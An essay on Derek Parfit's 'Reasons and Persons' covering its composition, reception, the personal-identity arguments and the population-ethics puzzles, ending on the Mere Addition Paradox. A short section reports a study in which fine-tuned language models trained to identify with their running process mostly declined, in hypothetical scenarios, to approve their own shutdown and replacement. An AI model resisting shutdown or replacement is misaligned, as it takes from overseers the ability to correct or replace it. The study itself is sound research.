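# Derek Parfit's Reasons and Persons (1984): its arguments, reception and influence

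## The book, its making and its way of arguing

*Reasons and Persons* (1984) is a work of moral philosophy by the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017). It is about what people have reason to do and what it is for one person to go on existing through time. Parfit thought that most people have false beliefs about the second, and that anyone who gives up those beliefs should also revise some views about rationality and morality. The book has 154 sections in four parts, with a concluding chapter and ten appendices. In *Derek Parfit*, his biographer Edmonds (2023) credits the book with putting him among the foremost moral philosophers of the last hundred years.

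### How the book came about

Parfit's parents were medical missionaries in Chengdu, in western China, and brought him back to Britain in 1945. He read history at Oxford and never took a degree in philosophy. Dancy's memoir for the British Academy, *Derek Parfit* (2020), dates his move to philosophy to January 1966, during a two-year fellowship in the United States. In *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit credited the move to a book by the philosopher David Wiggins, especially its discussion of real patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected to treat epilepsy.

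In 1967 he won a fellowship at All Souls, an Oxford college, and in 1971 he published "Personal Identity", the paper that made his name. He argued that the question "Will that future person be me?" need not always have an answer. He also argued that believing it must have one does harm, because this belief makes self-interest seem more rationally compelling than any moral principle and makes people more depressed by the thought of ageing and death. He develops both claims at much greater length in Part Three of the book.

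Parfit took thirteen years to get from the paper to the book. When he applied in 1973 to stay on at All Souls, he promised three books: one on personal identity, one on rationality, and one on the same questions about societies rather than individuals. None appeared, and by 1975 he was reporting that he had got stuck and might write on future generations instead. When he applied for a senior post in 1980, the college was unwilling to appoint him. It eventually extended his existing fellowship to 1984 and warned that he would have to leave if he had not published a sufficiently substantial book by then.

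Parfit sent a draft to over a hundred philosophers, as Dancy recalls, and thanked fifty-six of them for comments. The acknowledgements are dated 12 September 1983, the day before the text went to the printer, and Parfit admits in them that he had no time to make all the revisions the comments called for. Shelly Kagan's comments alone were half as long as the draft, and Parfit reckoned that crediting them properly would have taken at least sixty endnotes. A month after publication, All Souls gave him the senior fellowship.

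Parfit kept correcting the text after publication. For the 1986 paperback he withdrew his support for one psychological account of personal identity, because it conflicted with his view that nobody should try to decide between such accounts. For the 1987 printing he removed an apparent circularity from his statements of two rival criteria of identity and widened his definition of Reductionism, the view that a person's identity over time consists only in more particular physical and psychological facts. These changes affect the central definitions of Part Three, so it matters which printing a critic quotes.

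### Four questions and a common word

In Part One, Parfit asks whether it counts against a theory if people achieve its aims less well by following it, or trying to. In Part Two, he asks whether a rational person must care equally about every period of their life. Part Three is about what a person's continued existence involves, and whether it is what matters in survival. In Part Four, he asks how to judge choices that affect who will exist in the future and how many people there will be.

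Four theories, which Parfit calls by their initials, carry much of the argument:

- The Self-interest Theory (S) is a theory of rationality that gives each person one ultimate aim, that his or her own life go as well as possible.
- On the Present-aim Theory (P), what a person has most reason to do is what best achieves his or her present aims, though one version counts some aims as irrational or required.
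- Consequentialism (C) is a moral theory that gives everyone the same ultimate aim, that outcomes be as good as possible.
- Common-Sense Morality (M) is the ordinary view that people have special duties to certain others, such as their own children.

Parfit waits until the concluding chapter to say what his conclusions have in common, which is that reasons for acting should in various ways become more "impersonal" (p. 443 of the 1987 printing). Part One ends with a revised morality under which parents sometimes ought not to put their own children first. In Part Two he rejects S, the theory that gives most weight to the boundary between one life and another. In Part Three he argues that persons exist only in the way that nations do, and that someone could describe a whole life without claiming that any person lives it. In Part Four he concludes that the right principle about future people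 will concern the quality and quantity of lives, not what is good or bad for anyone in particular. Parfit concedes that the pattern has exceptions. The version of P that he accepts is in one way more personal than S, since it gives more weight to what each agent happens to value.

Dancy and Bernard Williams both give reasons to doubt that the word fully unifies the book. Dancy regards Part Four as freestanding, because its paradoxes do not derive from the three earlier parts and it grew out of a class that Parfit taught with James Griffin and Jonathan Glover from 1968. Williams, then among Britain's leading moral philosophers, saw a conflict between Parts Three and Four when he reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in 1984. He objected that the puzzles of Part Four all depend on whether people have "a life worth living", yet the reader has just learned from Part Three to distrust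 the moral importance of a whole life. I think Dancy describes the book better, because the four parts reach conclusions of a similar form by separate arguments, and a reader can reject one argument and keep the others.

### Cases, consistency and very little metaethics

Parfit took the distinction between descriptive and revisionary philosophy from Peter Strawson, one of his teachers. Descriptive philosophy explains and justifies what people instinctively assume, while revisionary philosophy challenges it. "By temperament, I am a revisionist," Parfit writes (p. x), making an exception only for his "dreary" first chapter.

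Parfit does almost no metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and whether moral claims can be true. He calls deriving morality from a theory of moral reasoning the High Road, and simply appealing to intuitions the Low Road (p. 447). He admits that he often takes the Low Road, but says that one of his main aims was to explore the arguments in between. An author can show that a theory defeats its own aims, or point to a fact whose moral importance everyone has missed, such as the harm that many people do together when no one of them makes a perceptible difference. An author can also expose a flaw in a theory's structure. For example, the self-interest theory (S) requires neutrality between the times in a life but rejects neutrality between people, so its defenders face objections both from people who accept both kinds of neutrality and from people who reject both.

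Parfit does much of this work through short, titled cases. Venetian Memories (p. 220) is typical. John Locke had held that memory makes someone the same person over time, and Bishop Butler had objected that this is circular, since people can remember only their own experiences. Parfit imagines that surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane, who has never been to Italy, now seems to remember lightning striking a Venetian bell-tower and the funnel of a passing tug-boat. Paul did see this, and has kept the newspaper that reported it. Jane should conclude, Parfit says, that she has an accurate "quasi-memory" of Paul's experience. Quasi-memory is like memory except that the experience need not have been one's own, so a theory of identity can appeal to it without circularity. The case separates accurately recalling an experience from being the person who had it, which always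 go together in ordinary life, and it requires no intuition about who Jane is.

### The dispute over fantastic cases

But surgeons cannot copy memories, and the most famous case in the book involves a machine that sends people to Mars. Parfit quotes the American philosopher W. V. Quine's complaint that using such stories assumes words have a "logical force beyond what our past needs have invested them with" (p. 200). The objection is that human concepts developed to deal with the actual world, so there is no reason to expect them to give answers in a wildly different one.

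Parfit replies that the criticism might be fair if people had no reactions to these cases. But most people react strongly, and their reactions reveal beliefs about themselves rather than about words. These beliefs also cover their ordinary lives. He also distinguishes cases that break the laws of nature, which he calls deeply impossible, from those that are only technically impossible (p. 219). Whether impossibility matters depends on the question, and even deeply impossible cases can be useful. Einstein, for example, asked what he would see if he travelled alongside a beam of light.

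He held other people's examples to this standard too. Robert Nozick had argued against utilitarianism by imagining a "Utility Monster" who gains so much from every resource that utilitarianism would require sacrificing everyone else to it. Parfit answers that, in a world of billions, the Monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as any life we know, and that nobody can imagine such a life even dimly (p. 389). That weakens the example, though he allows that even a deeply impossible case may partly test a moral principle. His own enormous populations in Part Four are easier to imagine, because the reader needs only to imagine a poor life and then a great many of them.

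Strawson, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books in June 1984, sided with Parfit on method. He thought philosophers should put concepts under every strain that imagination can suggest within the bounds of logic, and "test our concepts to the point of near destruction." Williams, in the London Review of Books, thought Parfit's replies were good as far as metaphysics goes. If concepts simply failed in strange conditions, that could explain why people do not know what to say about some unlikely cases, but hardly why they seem to know exactly what to say about others just as unlikely. But Williams doubted the step to ethics. He thought that how impersonal anyone's outlook should be must surely depend on what the world is actually like. If the experiences making up a person are in fact tightly bound together, and that person feels quite distinct from everyone else, Williams could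 not see why learning from metaphysics that one is only "a fuzzy set of experiences" should change how one feels or acts.

I think Williams identified the real weakness, though it affects less of the book than it may seem to. An imaginary case can show that people hold a belief, and Parfit argues separately that the belief is false, but this does not settle whether its falsity should change how anyone lives. Parfit takes that further step in Part Three. Most of Part One does not need it, because there he discusses real problems that many people cause together, such as overfishing, pollution and overpopulation.

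Williams had a second worry, which also applies to Part Four. Most people think that the prospect of a miserable life is a reason not to have a child, but that the prospect of a happy one is no reason to have a child. Parfit argues against this asymmetry. Williams found the asymmetry "as clearly valid as anything is in this area" and could not see how a theory gets the power to cancel it. Parfit had declined to do metaethics, so he had little to say in reply beyond his remark in the introduction that the best way to explain how ethics can make progress is to make some.

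### Reception, and the book that grew out of the replies

Williams and Strawson had both commented on drafts of the book, and both admired it. Strawson wrote that very few works in the subject could compare with it in scope, fertility and cogency. Dancy remembers "a sense of doors opening" at a time when, as he recalls, moral philosophy consisted almost entirely of metaethics. His picture of the field may be a little too simple, since Williams began his review by observing that philosophers had been working on practical problems for a decade.

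The hostile notice came from Letwin (1984) in the Spectator. In *The person vanishes*, Letwin called the book "a profound attack on Western civilisation" and said that Parfit sees no more reason to believe in persons than in unicorns. This misreads Parfit, who says outright that people exist (p. 223). His comparison with unicorns is about a self that exists separately from brain, body and experiences (p. 224). Letwin made a better point in arguing that self-interest may include the desire to benefit others, and so need not be the opposite of altruism. Persson (1985), in a Swedish journal, made the same observation about one version of the self-interest theory (S).

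Persson complained chiefly about the book's composition. He thought Parfit had sacrificed order to fit in all his ideas, so that the book was closer to a record of his thoughts than to a unified work. In Persson's view, Parfit's criticism grew into a positive theory only on personal identity. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, praised Parfit's "architectonic sensibility" but spent much of a long article rejecting his case for impersonality. A reader who wants a single system will probably agree with Persson. Despite his complaint, Persson predicted that the book would shape English-language discussion of its subjects for a long time.

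The journal *Ethics* held a symposium on the book in July 1986, and Parfit answered his critics in *Comments* (1986), which runs to about forty pages. He had already used their papers to make corrections to the paperback. In the 1990s Dancy assembled a volume of critical essays to which Parfit was to reply, but the replies grew until the project needed three volumes. Parfit then realised that he was building a framework of his own and withdrew. Blackwell published the essays without his replies as *Reading Parfit* (1997), about six years late according to the review in The Philosophers' Magazine.

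The withdrawn material became the start of *On What Matters*, which appeared in two volumes in 2011 and a third in 2017. One of Parfit's two aims in it was to show that three rival traditions in ethics can agree. On his combined formula, an act is wrong when it is ruled out by principles that would make things go best, that are the only ones everyone could will, and that nobody could reasonably reject. Dancy objects that this omits a fourth tradition, W. D. Ross's, in which duties such as keeping promises each count for or against an act but do not on their own settle whether it is right.

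The other aim was to supply the metaethics missing from the first book. Parfit feared that if values rest only on what people care about, then nothing really matters, and he argued that there are moral truths which no one's attitudes create. Dancy finds no positive account of what such truths consist in. Even if they exist, Williams's question remains, because a firm conviction about a particular case might still be a better guide to them than a systematic theory. Parfit never gave up hoping to publish an improved *Reasons and Persons* so that the original could go out of print.

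*Reasons and Persons* has stayed in use. In *Introduction to the Collection*, which opens a 2020 volume of essays on the book, Sauchelli calls it a "contemporary classic" that psychologists and even economists read. Jeff McMahan, who helped to compile the book's bibliography in 1983, has since edited or co-edited three more volumes. The essays in McMahan and colleagues (2021), *Principles and persons*, mainly take up issues from the book, while those in McMahan and colleagues (2022), *Ethics and existence*, are mostly new work on the problems of Part Four. The newest volume, McMahan (2025), *Derek Parfit*, covers his life and thought. According to its publisher, philosophers widely regarded Parfit, at his death, as the best moral philosopher in well over a century. Much of this praise comes from Parfit's friends and pupils, but Adams and Persson, who rejected central arguments of the book,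 also thought that philosophers had to reckon with it.

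## Personal identity and what matters in survival

Part Three of *Reasons and Persons* is about what it is for someone to go on existing. Parfit thinks most people hold a false view about this without knowing it, and he begins with a story that reveals the view.

A traveller steps into a Teletransporter on Earth. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell, then sends the information by radio to Mars, where a machine builds a copy out of new matter. The man who wakes on Mars seems to remember the traveller's whole life and has the same cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some readers think this is just a fast way to travel, while others think the traveller has died and been replaced by someone exactly like him.

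In Parfit's next version of the story, the Branch-Line Case, a new scanner leaves the traveller's body in place but damages his heart, so that he will die within a few days. He can talk over an intercom to his Replica on Mars, who promises to care for his wife and children and to finish his book. The two men are clearly different people, since neither feels anything when someone pinches the other. Parfit denies the natural conclusion that the man on Earth faces something almost as bad as ordinary death. He claims that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival (p. 201), and he spends much of Part Three defending that claim.

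### What makes someone the same person

Two white billiard balls may be qualitatively identical, or exactly alike, and still be two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it changes qualitatively but remains numerically identical to the earlier white ball, which means it is the same ball. People who worry about their future are concerned with numerical identity, since someone may expect marriage to change them completely and still expect to be alive afterward.

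Parfit considers two main accounts of people's numerical identity over time. On the Physical Criterion, a later person is the same person as an earlier one if and only if he has enough of the earlier person's brain for it to be the brain of a living person, and this physical continuity has not branched. On the Psychological Criterion, the two must be psychologically continuous, with the right kind of cause and again without branching.

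Parfit distinguishes psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of particular direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief. It comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong when the number of links over a day is at least half the number that hold over every day in nearly every actual life. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of seventy who remembers almost nothing of being ten may be only weakly connected to that girl, yet she is continuous with her through all the days in between.

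Identity is transitive, meaning that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Strong connectedness is not transitive, so identity cannot consist in it. Continuity is transitive, but Parfit regards connectedness as more important (p. 206), and several of his practical conclusions rest on this judgement.

On the Physical Criterion, the Replica on Mars is not the traveller. On the Psychological Criterion, whether the Replica is the traveller depends on what counts as the right kind of cause. The Narrow version requires the normal cause, which includes the continued existence of the brain, so the traveller does not survive. The Wide version allows any reliable cause and the Widest version allows any cause, so the traveller survives on both. Parfit thinks we don't need to choose between these versions. If a blind person got artificial eyes that produced accurate visual experiences, this would be just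 as good as seeing, even though someone might insist that it was not really seeing (pp. 208–9).

### Reductionism

Both criteria are versions of Reductionism, because they reduce identity to more particular facts about a brain, a body and a series of interrelated physical and mental events. France exists, but not separately from its citizens and territory, and Parfit thinks the same is true of persons.

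A Non-Reductionist believes that a person is a separately existing entity, such as a soul, or at least that identity is a further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity. Parfit concedes that this might have been true. Suppose a Japanese woman claimed to remember burying a bracelet as a Celtic warrior in the Bronze Age, archaeologists found it where she said it was, and most people alive could pass similar tests. This would be evidence that something other than a brain carries memories from one life to another (p. 227).

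No such evidence exists, and Parfit thinks the operations on epileptic patients that first drew him to philosophy count against the view. When surgeons disconnected the two hemispheres, each patient seemed to have two streams of consciousness, neither aware of the other. A Non-Reductionist usually explains the unity of a set of experiences by saying that one person has them all. But if there is only one person, he has the experiences in both streams, so the fact that he has them cannot explain why they form two separate unities (pp. 249–50).

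Parfit argues that if Reductionism is true, what matters in survival is Relation R, which is psychological connectedness, psychological continuity or both, with the right kind of cause. He makes a separate and more controversial claim that the right kind of cause could be any cause (p. 215).

### The Combined Spectrum

Bernard Williams had argued against psychological accounts of identity by imagining a surgeon who will wipe someone's memories, give him Napoleon's character, and then cause him great pain. The victim would still dread the pain, which suggests that he expects to feel it himself. Parfit responds by turning the case into a long series, in which each operation does slightly more than the one before.

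Parfit's Combined Spectrum is a series of imagined cases in which scientists replace more and more of a patient's cells with ones modelled on those of Greta Garbo at the age of thirty. In the first case they do nothing. A little further on, the patient loses some memories and starts to enjoy acting. In the last case they destroy the patient's brain and body and build a replica of Garbo from new matter.

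The patient clearly survives in the first case and clearly does not in the last. So either a few extra cells make the difference between life and death somewhere in between, or in some cases the question "Will that person be me?" has no answer. Parfit finds a sharp line very hard to believe. Neighbouring cases differ only trivially, and carrying out the operations would not locate the line, because who someone is does not depend on who he thinks he is. He concludes that identity can be indeterminate (pp. 238–9). He calls the question "empty" in the central cases, since anyone who knows which cells and memories will remain already knows everything that will happen.

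Some philosophers would accept the sharp line, because they think that even a word like "heap" has an exact boundary that nobody can discover. Parfit has no proof against them. But he points out that if people simply chose where to draw the line, it would be irrational to think that the case just before it is as good as survival and the case just after it is as bad as death (p. 241). Much the same applies to a hidden line, since it would also separate two cases that hardly differ.

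### The argument from division

The Combined Spectrum concerns whether identity is always determinate. To show that identity is not what matters, Parfit uses a case that he takes from David Wiggins. A man's body is fatally injured, and so are the brains of his two identical brothers. Surgeons divide his brain and transplant one half into each brother's body. Both of the people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. Parfit assumes that either half of this man's brain could support his full mental life, and admits that surgeons will probably never be able to divide the lower brain. The argument runs as follows:

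1. The man would survive if surgeons successfully transplanted his whole brain into a new body.
2. People have survived the destruction of one hemisphere. So he would also survive if surgeons transplanted half of his brain and destroyed the other half.
3. When both transplants succeed, his relation to each resulting person is the same, in itself, as his relation to the single survivor in step 2.
4. The two resulting people are different from each other, so he cannot be identical with both. Nothing could make him one rather than the other, and the best description is that he is neither.
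5. Whether his relation to a future person contains what matters in survival depends on that relation, and hardly at all on whether someone else also exists.
6. So his relation to each resulting person contains what matters, although neither of them is him. Identity is not what matters.

Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" (p. 256). Someone might reject step 4 and say the man survives as a single person with two bodies. But the two could live far apart, meet years later and play tennis without recognising each other, and it is hard to believe that one person would be playing against himself. David Lewis proposed that two people had shared the original body all along. Parfit thinks this and similar suggestions distort the concept of a person too much.

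The argument depends most on step 5, which Parfit supports with a variation on the case. Suppose that half of the man's brain is already in the body of Jack, one of the brothers, when someone in another wing of the hospital drops the other half on a concrete floor. The man then wakes up in Jack's body. If the second transplant had succeeded, he would have been neither of the resulting people. Anyone who thinks that identity is what matters must therefore say that the accident saved his life.

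Parfit accepts that having two successors makes some difference. Both would want to write the same book and live with the same woman, though one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher. Such differences might make division somewhat better or worse than ordinary survival, but they cannot make it as bad as death.

This is the best argument in Part Three, but it does not settle the case of the Teletransporter. After division, each successor has half of the original brain, so Relation R has its normal cause. A reader can accept all six steps and still agree with Thomas Nagel, who thought his survival required the survival of his brain. To settle that case, Parfit needs his further claim that any cause of Relation R is enough, and Adams finds little support for it beyond the intuition that only the effect matters.

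### Death, and what would change in a life

Parfit reports that he found his view of personal identity consoling. His life had seemed like a glass tunnel, through which he moved faster every year towards the darkness at the end. When he came to hold this view, the walls disappeared. He became less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about the lives of others, and his death seemed to him less bad (p. 281). It would break the more direct links between his present experiences and future ones, but there would still be memories of him and thoughts that he had influenced.

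Parfit never claimed to be fully at ease with this conclusion. Pressing the green button would still frighten him, as looking down from a skyscraper frightens someone who knows the window is safe. He also saw that a Non-Reductionist could find the conclusion bleak, because if teletransportation lacks the further fact people want, so does every night's sleep. From that standpoint, ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and replicated (p. 280).

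Psychological connectedness is one of the things that matter in survival, and it usually weakens over decades. Parfit argues that it cannot be irrational to care less when one of the reasons for caring holds to a lesser degree. Someone may therefore rationally care less about pain in old age than about equal pain next year, which the Self-interest Theory (S) rules out.

Parfit denies that this excuses recklessness, arguing that great imprudence is morally wrong even if it is not irrational. His example is a boy who starts smoking, hardly caring that it may make him suffer greatly fifty years later (pp. 319–20). The boy's attitude to his future self resembles an attitude to another person, and it would be wrong to treat another person that way. Williams objected in the London Review of Books that if imprudence is immorality, "then suicide is murder." Parfit can avoid this consequence because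 a duty to one's future self need not be exactly as strong as a duty to a stranger, but he needs to say how strong it is.

Reductionism may also change how we think about punishment and promises. If a criminal is now only weakly connected to the person who committed the crime, he may deserve less punishment. Parfit also considers the Extreme Claim that nobody ever deserves punishment if Reductionism is true. In the book he held that people could defensibly accept or deny this claim, but by 1986 he doubted that they could defensibly deny it.

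To discuss promises, Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who plans to give the peasants the land he will inherit. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, the nobleman signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks the nobleman's wife might plausibly believe that this man cannot release her from the promise, because she made it to an earlier self (p. 327).

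Reductionism also affects how we should distribute benefits and burdens. Most people think it fair to impose a hardship on a child for the sake of that child's own adult life, but not for the sake of someone else. If a child's relation to their adult self is partly like a relation to another person, principles of fair distribution may apply within a life as well as between lives. But Parfit also thinks these principles may deserve less weight, because the boundaries between lives are less deep. This makes it more plausible to care about the quality of experiences and less about whose they are (p. 346), which brings him closer to utilitarianism.

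### Does the metaphysics change anything?

Williams saw no obvious reason why someone who feels sharply distinct from other people should feel differently after learning some metaphysics. In his review, he also pointed out that Parfit's treatment of the imaginary cases leaves out people's ability to imagine having a future pain, as well as expect that it will occur. It seems that whether they can appropriately imagine having it cannot be indeterminate. Williams thought that Parfit missed this because he looked at experience from the outside.

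Parfit could have answered with his own example of Jane, who has Paul's memories of Venice. The memories come to her as if from the inside, but she should not conclude that the experiences were hers. Similarly, a patient in the middle of the Combined Spectrum could vividly imagine the later person's pain without settling whose pain it will be. This reply would make Williams's point less damaging to Reductionism, but it would not show that the patient should care less about the pain.

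Adams develops this side of the objection by arguing that most people's concern for themselves and those they love does not rest on inferring the importance of identity from a theory of what persons are, so it may survive if the theory is false. He cites the philosopher Susan Wolf, who says that Parfit convinced her of Reductionism without reducing her interest in persons at all. Wolf also notes that small children are only weakly connected to the adults they will become. If parents cared less about weakly connected futures, they would have little reason to make a child unhappy now for the sake of the adult.

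Parfit replied to Wolf that a desire may have good effects and still be irrational. Adams therefore directly defends the rationality of our ordinary concern for identity. He argues that people treat their whole lives as projects, and that marriages, long mortgages and twenty-year works of scholarship would not make sense otherwise. This creates a presumption that the concern is rational, and the cases of division and teletransportation do little to weaken it. If people often divided, it might become sensible to care about something other than identity, but that does not show what it is sensible to care about now.

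Adams's objection is stronger still on punishment. Parfit argued that the Replica in the Branch-Line Case is innocent of the traveller's earlier crimes because he is not the traveller. He also argued that this intuition depends on belief in a deep further fact. Adams answers that the intuition shows only that guilt requires identity, whatever identity consists in, and that in ordinary cases the criminal is the same person. He adds that almost everyone is a Reductionist about nations and still thinks nations can be guilty.

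Adams also changes the story of the Russian. In his version, the couple are conservatives when young, the wife promises never to let her husband give land away, and both later become liberals. Adams thinks the husband could then release her from the promise, although he has changed just as much as Parfit's nobleman. If so, readers' sympathy for the nobleman's early ideals explains their verdict better than the loss of an earlier self. These arguments seriously damage the Extreme Claim and the treatment of promises. They are less effective against the weaker claim, which Adams says he does not wish to dispute, that it is not irrational to care less about a distant self.

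In "Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency" (1989), Christine Korsgaard argued that the need to act, rather than a deep self, explains why people treat their lives as unified even if Reductionism is true. People have conflicting desires but only one body each to act with, so they have to settle the conflicts and act as single agents. Most of what they do also belongs to plans that take years, and in choosing these plans they already identify with the person who will carry them out.

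But Parfit's discussion of division contains a reply. A man about to divide could intend that one successor roam the world and the other stay at home, and both would inherit these intentions (p. 261). Planning would then link him to people who are not him. Korsgaard's argument gives a reason to care about whoever will continue one's projects, who in ordinary life is oneself. It does not show that identity is what matters when someone else would continue them.

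Mark Johnston, in "Human Concerns without Superlative Selves" (1997), defended ordinary concern for oneself, one's friends and one's family, arguing that it never depended on a belief in souls. He allowed that someone facing division might reasonably extend this concern to both successors, but thought that such a strange case should not overturn ordinary concern elsewhere. He also attacked the inference from the claim that identity just consists in other facts to the conclusion that only those facts can matter. By the same reasoning, he argued, nothing would matter if everything consisted in the movements of particles, since these do not matter in themselves.

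In "The Unimportance of Identity" (1995), Parfit answered this line of argument by limiting the inference to cases where people already know what will happen and the only question left is how to describe it. The inference therefore applies to whether to call a Replica "me", but not to whether someone is in pain, even if pain consists in physical events. This answers the example about particles. Johnston's other point still stands, because a practice that works well for nearly everyone does not become unreasonable just because it gives no good guidance in a case that nobody has faced.

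### What philosophers say about the Teletransporter

Philosophers remain divided. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a large poll of professional philosophers, about 40 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that teletransportation with new matter is death, and about 35 per cent towards the view that it is survival. On personal identity in general, about 44 per cent favoured a psychological view, 19 per cent a biological view and 15 per cent a further-fact view.

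A psychological view has more supporters than the claim that the traveller survives the Teletransporter, presumably because some of them think that psychological continuity must have its normal cause. Parfit thought that whether to call the outcome survival was an empty question, and that it would be about as good as survival either way, so neither answer quite expresses his position.

### Copies of AI systems

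Language models are routinely copied, since the same trained parameters, or weights, can run on many machines. The forum essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* discusses whether someone in a long conversation with a model is talking to one lasting thing. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested that this thing could be a "thread", a sequence of hardware instances that pass the conversation along, provided that the persona stays consistent enough. The essay connects his suggestion with Relation R and reports that another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, rejects this use of Parfit's idea. If Relation R can have any cause, as Parfit claims, then the change of hardware does not matter. But Relation R holds between mental states, so it applies here only if the model has memories and intentions in the relevant sense.

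Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tried to test Parfit's conclusion. They fine-tuned five models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the version, "I" meant the model's weights, its current running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or intentions. Hao and Ho described an identical deployment, with the same weights, memories, goal and preferences, and asked each model whether that deployment was itself. Before training, fewer than 1 per cent of answers were yes. Afterwards, the figure was 70 per cent for models trained to identify with their weights, 83 per cent for those trained to identify with their preferences, and zero for those trained to identify with the running process.

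They also asked the models to approve a plan to shut them down and give their work to a substitute. Models that identified with their preferences approved in 84 per cent of answers when the substitute was identical and in 13 per cent when it was an unrelated system. For models that identified with the running process, the figures were 11 and 5 per cent. The models made all of these choices in hypothetical scenarios.

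The results fit Parfit's conclusion less well than they may seem to. The training dialogues defined the model as anything with the same preferences, so a model that accepted such a substitute was still treating identity as what matters. Parfit claims that a successor can contain what matters while being someone else. The models trained to identify with the running process counted the copy as someone else and mostly refused the replacement, but their training had also defined the end of the process as their own end. Their answers match the ordinary reaction to the Branch-Line Case, a reaction Parfit thought mistaken.

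## Future generations, and how the book reached effective altruism

Part Four also begins with a fact about identity, but one much less controversial than anything in Part Three. If someone had not been conceived within a month of when they actually were, they would never have existed, because any child their parents conceived later would have grown from a different egg and sperm. A decision that changes the details of many people's lives will therefore, before long, change who exists.

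### The Non-Identity Problem

Parfit imagines a community that must choose whether to conserve certain resources or deplete them. Depleting them would make life slightly better for two centuries. For many centuries after that, life would be much worse than if the community had conserved them, though still worth living. The choice would also affect whom people marry and when they have children, so after a century or two, nobody living under one policy would have existed under the other. To illustrate this, Parfit asks how many people could truly say that they would still have existed if nobody had invented railways and motor cars (p. 361).

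The Non-Identity Problem is that a choice can lower the quality of future lives without being worse for anyone. The people who live in the depleted world would never have existed under Conservation, and their lives are worth living, so Depletion is not worse for them. Most people still think there is a moral reason not to choose Depletion, and we need some account of that reason other than the natural one, that Depletion would harm future people.

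An appeal to rights gives only part of the answer. Perhaps each generation has a right to opportunities as good as those of other generations. But people can waive their rights, and those who are glad to be alive might waive this one. Parfit recalls a middle-aged man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies (p. 364). His mother was 14 when she had him and his early years were hard, but he did not think she had wronged him. Also, in one version of Depletion, the later generations are still much better off than people are now, and it is hard to see why they would have a right to be even better off.

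Parfit also compares two women with inherited diseases that kill at about forty (p. 375). Jane has a child with her disease, when her only alternative is to have no child. Ruth's disease kills only males, and she could pay for in vitro fertilisation to ensure she had a daughter, but she saves the money and has a son who inherits the disease. The two children fare equally badly, but Ruth's choice is clearly more objectionable. The extra objection must concern the daughter she could have had, who never existed and so had no rights for Ruth to violate.

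Parfit's own principle, the Same Number Quality Claim (Q), compares how well off people are, regardless of who they are. It holds that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, it would be worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived (p. 360). Q explains why Depletion is worse, if the same number of people would live either way.

He adds that the objection to such a choice is just as strong even though the choice is worse for no one. To support this, he imagines two medical programmes, only one of which a government can afford. One would treat pregnant women for a condition that handicaps the child. The other would find women with a different, temporary condition and advise them to wait two months before conceiving. With either programme, parents would have 1,000 normal children a year instead of 1,000 handicapped ones. Cancelling the treatment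 would be worse for particular children, whom doctors could have cured, whereas cancelling the advice would be worse for nobody, because the handicapped children would not have existed if their mothers had waited. Parfit still judges the programmes equally worthwhile.

Adams was not sure he agreed, and changed the example so that doctors would treat eleven-year-olds who would otherwise develop the handicap after puberty. He thought most people would then put the existing children first. If so, Parfit's example shows at most that identity does not matter when we help people who are not yet born.

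### The Repugnant Conclusion

Q does not apply when the numbers of people differ, as they usually would. Parfit used "Theory X" for the wider theory of beneficence that would cover these cases and also explain Q.

The simplest candidate is the Total Principle, on which the best outcome contains the greatest quantity of whatever makes life worth living. Adding more people can always increase this quantity, however little each of them has. The principle therefore implies the Repugnant Conclusion. However well ten billion or more people might live, a world with far more people would be better if there were enough of them, even if their lives were only just worth living (p. 388).

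The Average Principle avoids this, but Parfit thinks its other implications are absurd. If the ancient Egyptians lived very well, a child conceived today is more likely to lower the average for all of history, so research in Egyptology would be relevant to whether to have children (p. 420). The principle also implies that if most people were in torment, they ought to have children whose torment would be slightly less severe, since this would raise the average (p. 422).

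Another view is that extra happiness stops adding value once there is enough of it. But Parfit thinks a similar limit on the badness of suffering is implausible. Imagine a vast population in which nearly everyone lives far better than most people do today, but one in every ten billion has a life of uncompensated suffering. If only the value of happiness has a limit, a large enough population of this kind would be worse than no population at all. Parfit calls the fully developed form of this result the Absurd Conclusion.

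Many people also want a theory to explain the Asymmetry, the view that there is a moral reason not to have a wretched child but none to have a happy one. Williams defended this view in his review. The Total Principle contradicts the Asymmetry because a happy child would add to the total.

### The Mere Addition Paradox

Parfit then argues that people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion probably hold inconsistent beliefs. The numbers below are illustrative, and any life above zero is worth living. Parfit thinks such comparisons are only rough.

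| Outcome | People | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1,000 at 100, plus 1,000 others at 40 | 140,000 | 70 |
| B | 2,000 at 80 | 160,000 | 80 |

The extra people in A+ live across an ocean that nobody has crossed. They have lives worth living and affect no one else. Parfit calls adding such people "mere addition". A+ contains inequality, but he denies that it would have been better if the worse-off people had never existed. So A+ is not worse than A.

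In B, 1,000 people have 20 less than in A+, and 1,000 have 40 more. B has a higher total and a higher average, and it is more equal. Someone who denies that B is better than A+ must hold that what happens to the best-off people matters most, and Parfit expects few readers to accept this.

But B also seems worse than A, since everyone in B has a lower quality of life than everyone in A. These three judgements cannot all be true. "Worse than" is transitive, so if A+ is worse than B, and B is worse than A, then A+ is worse than A, which contradicts the judgement that A+ is not worse than A.

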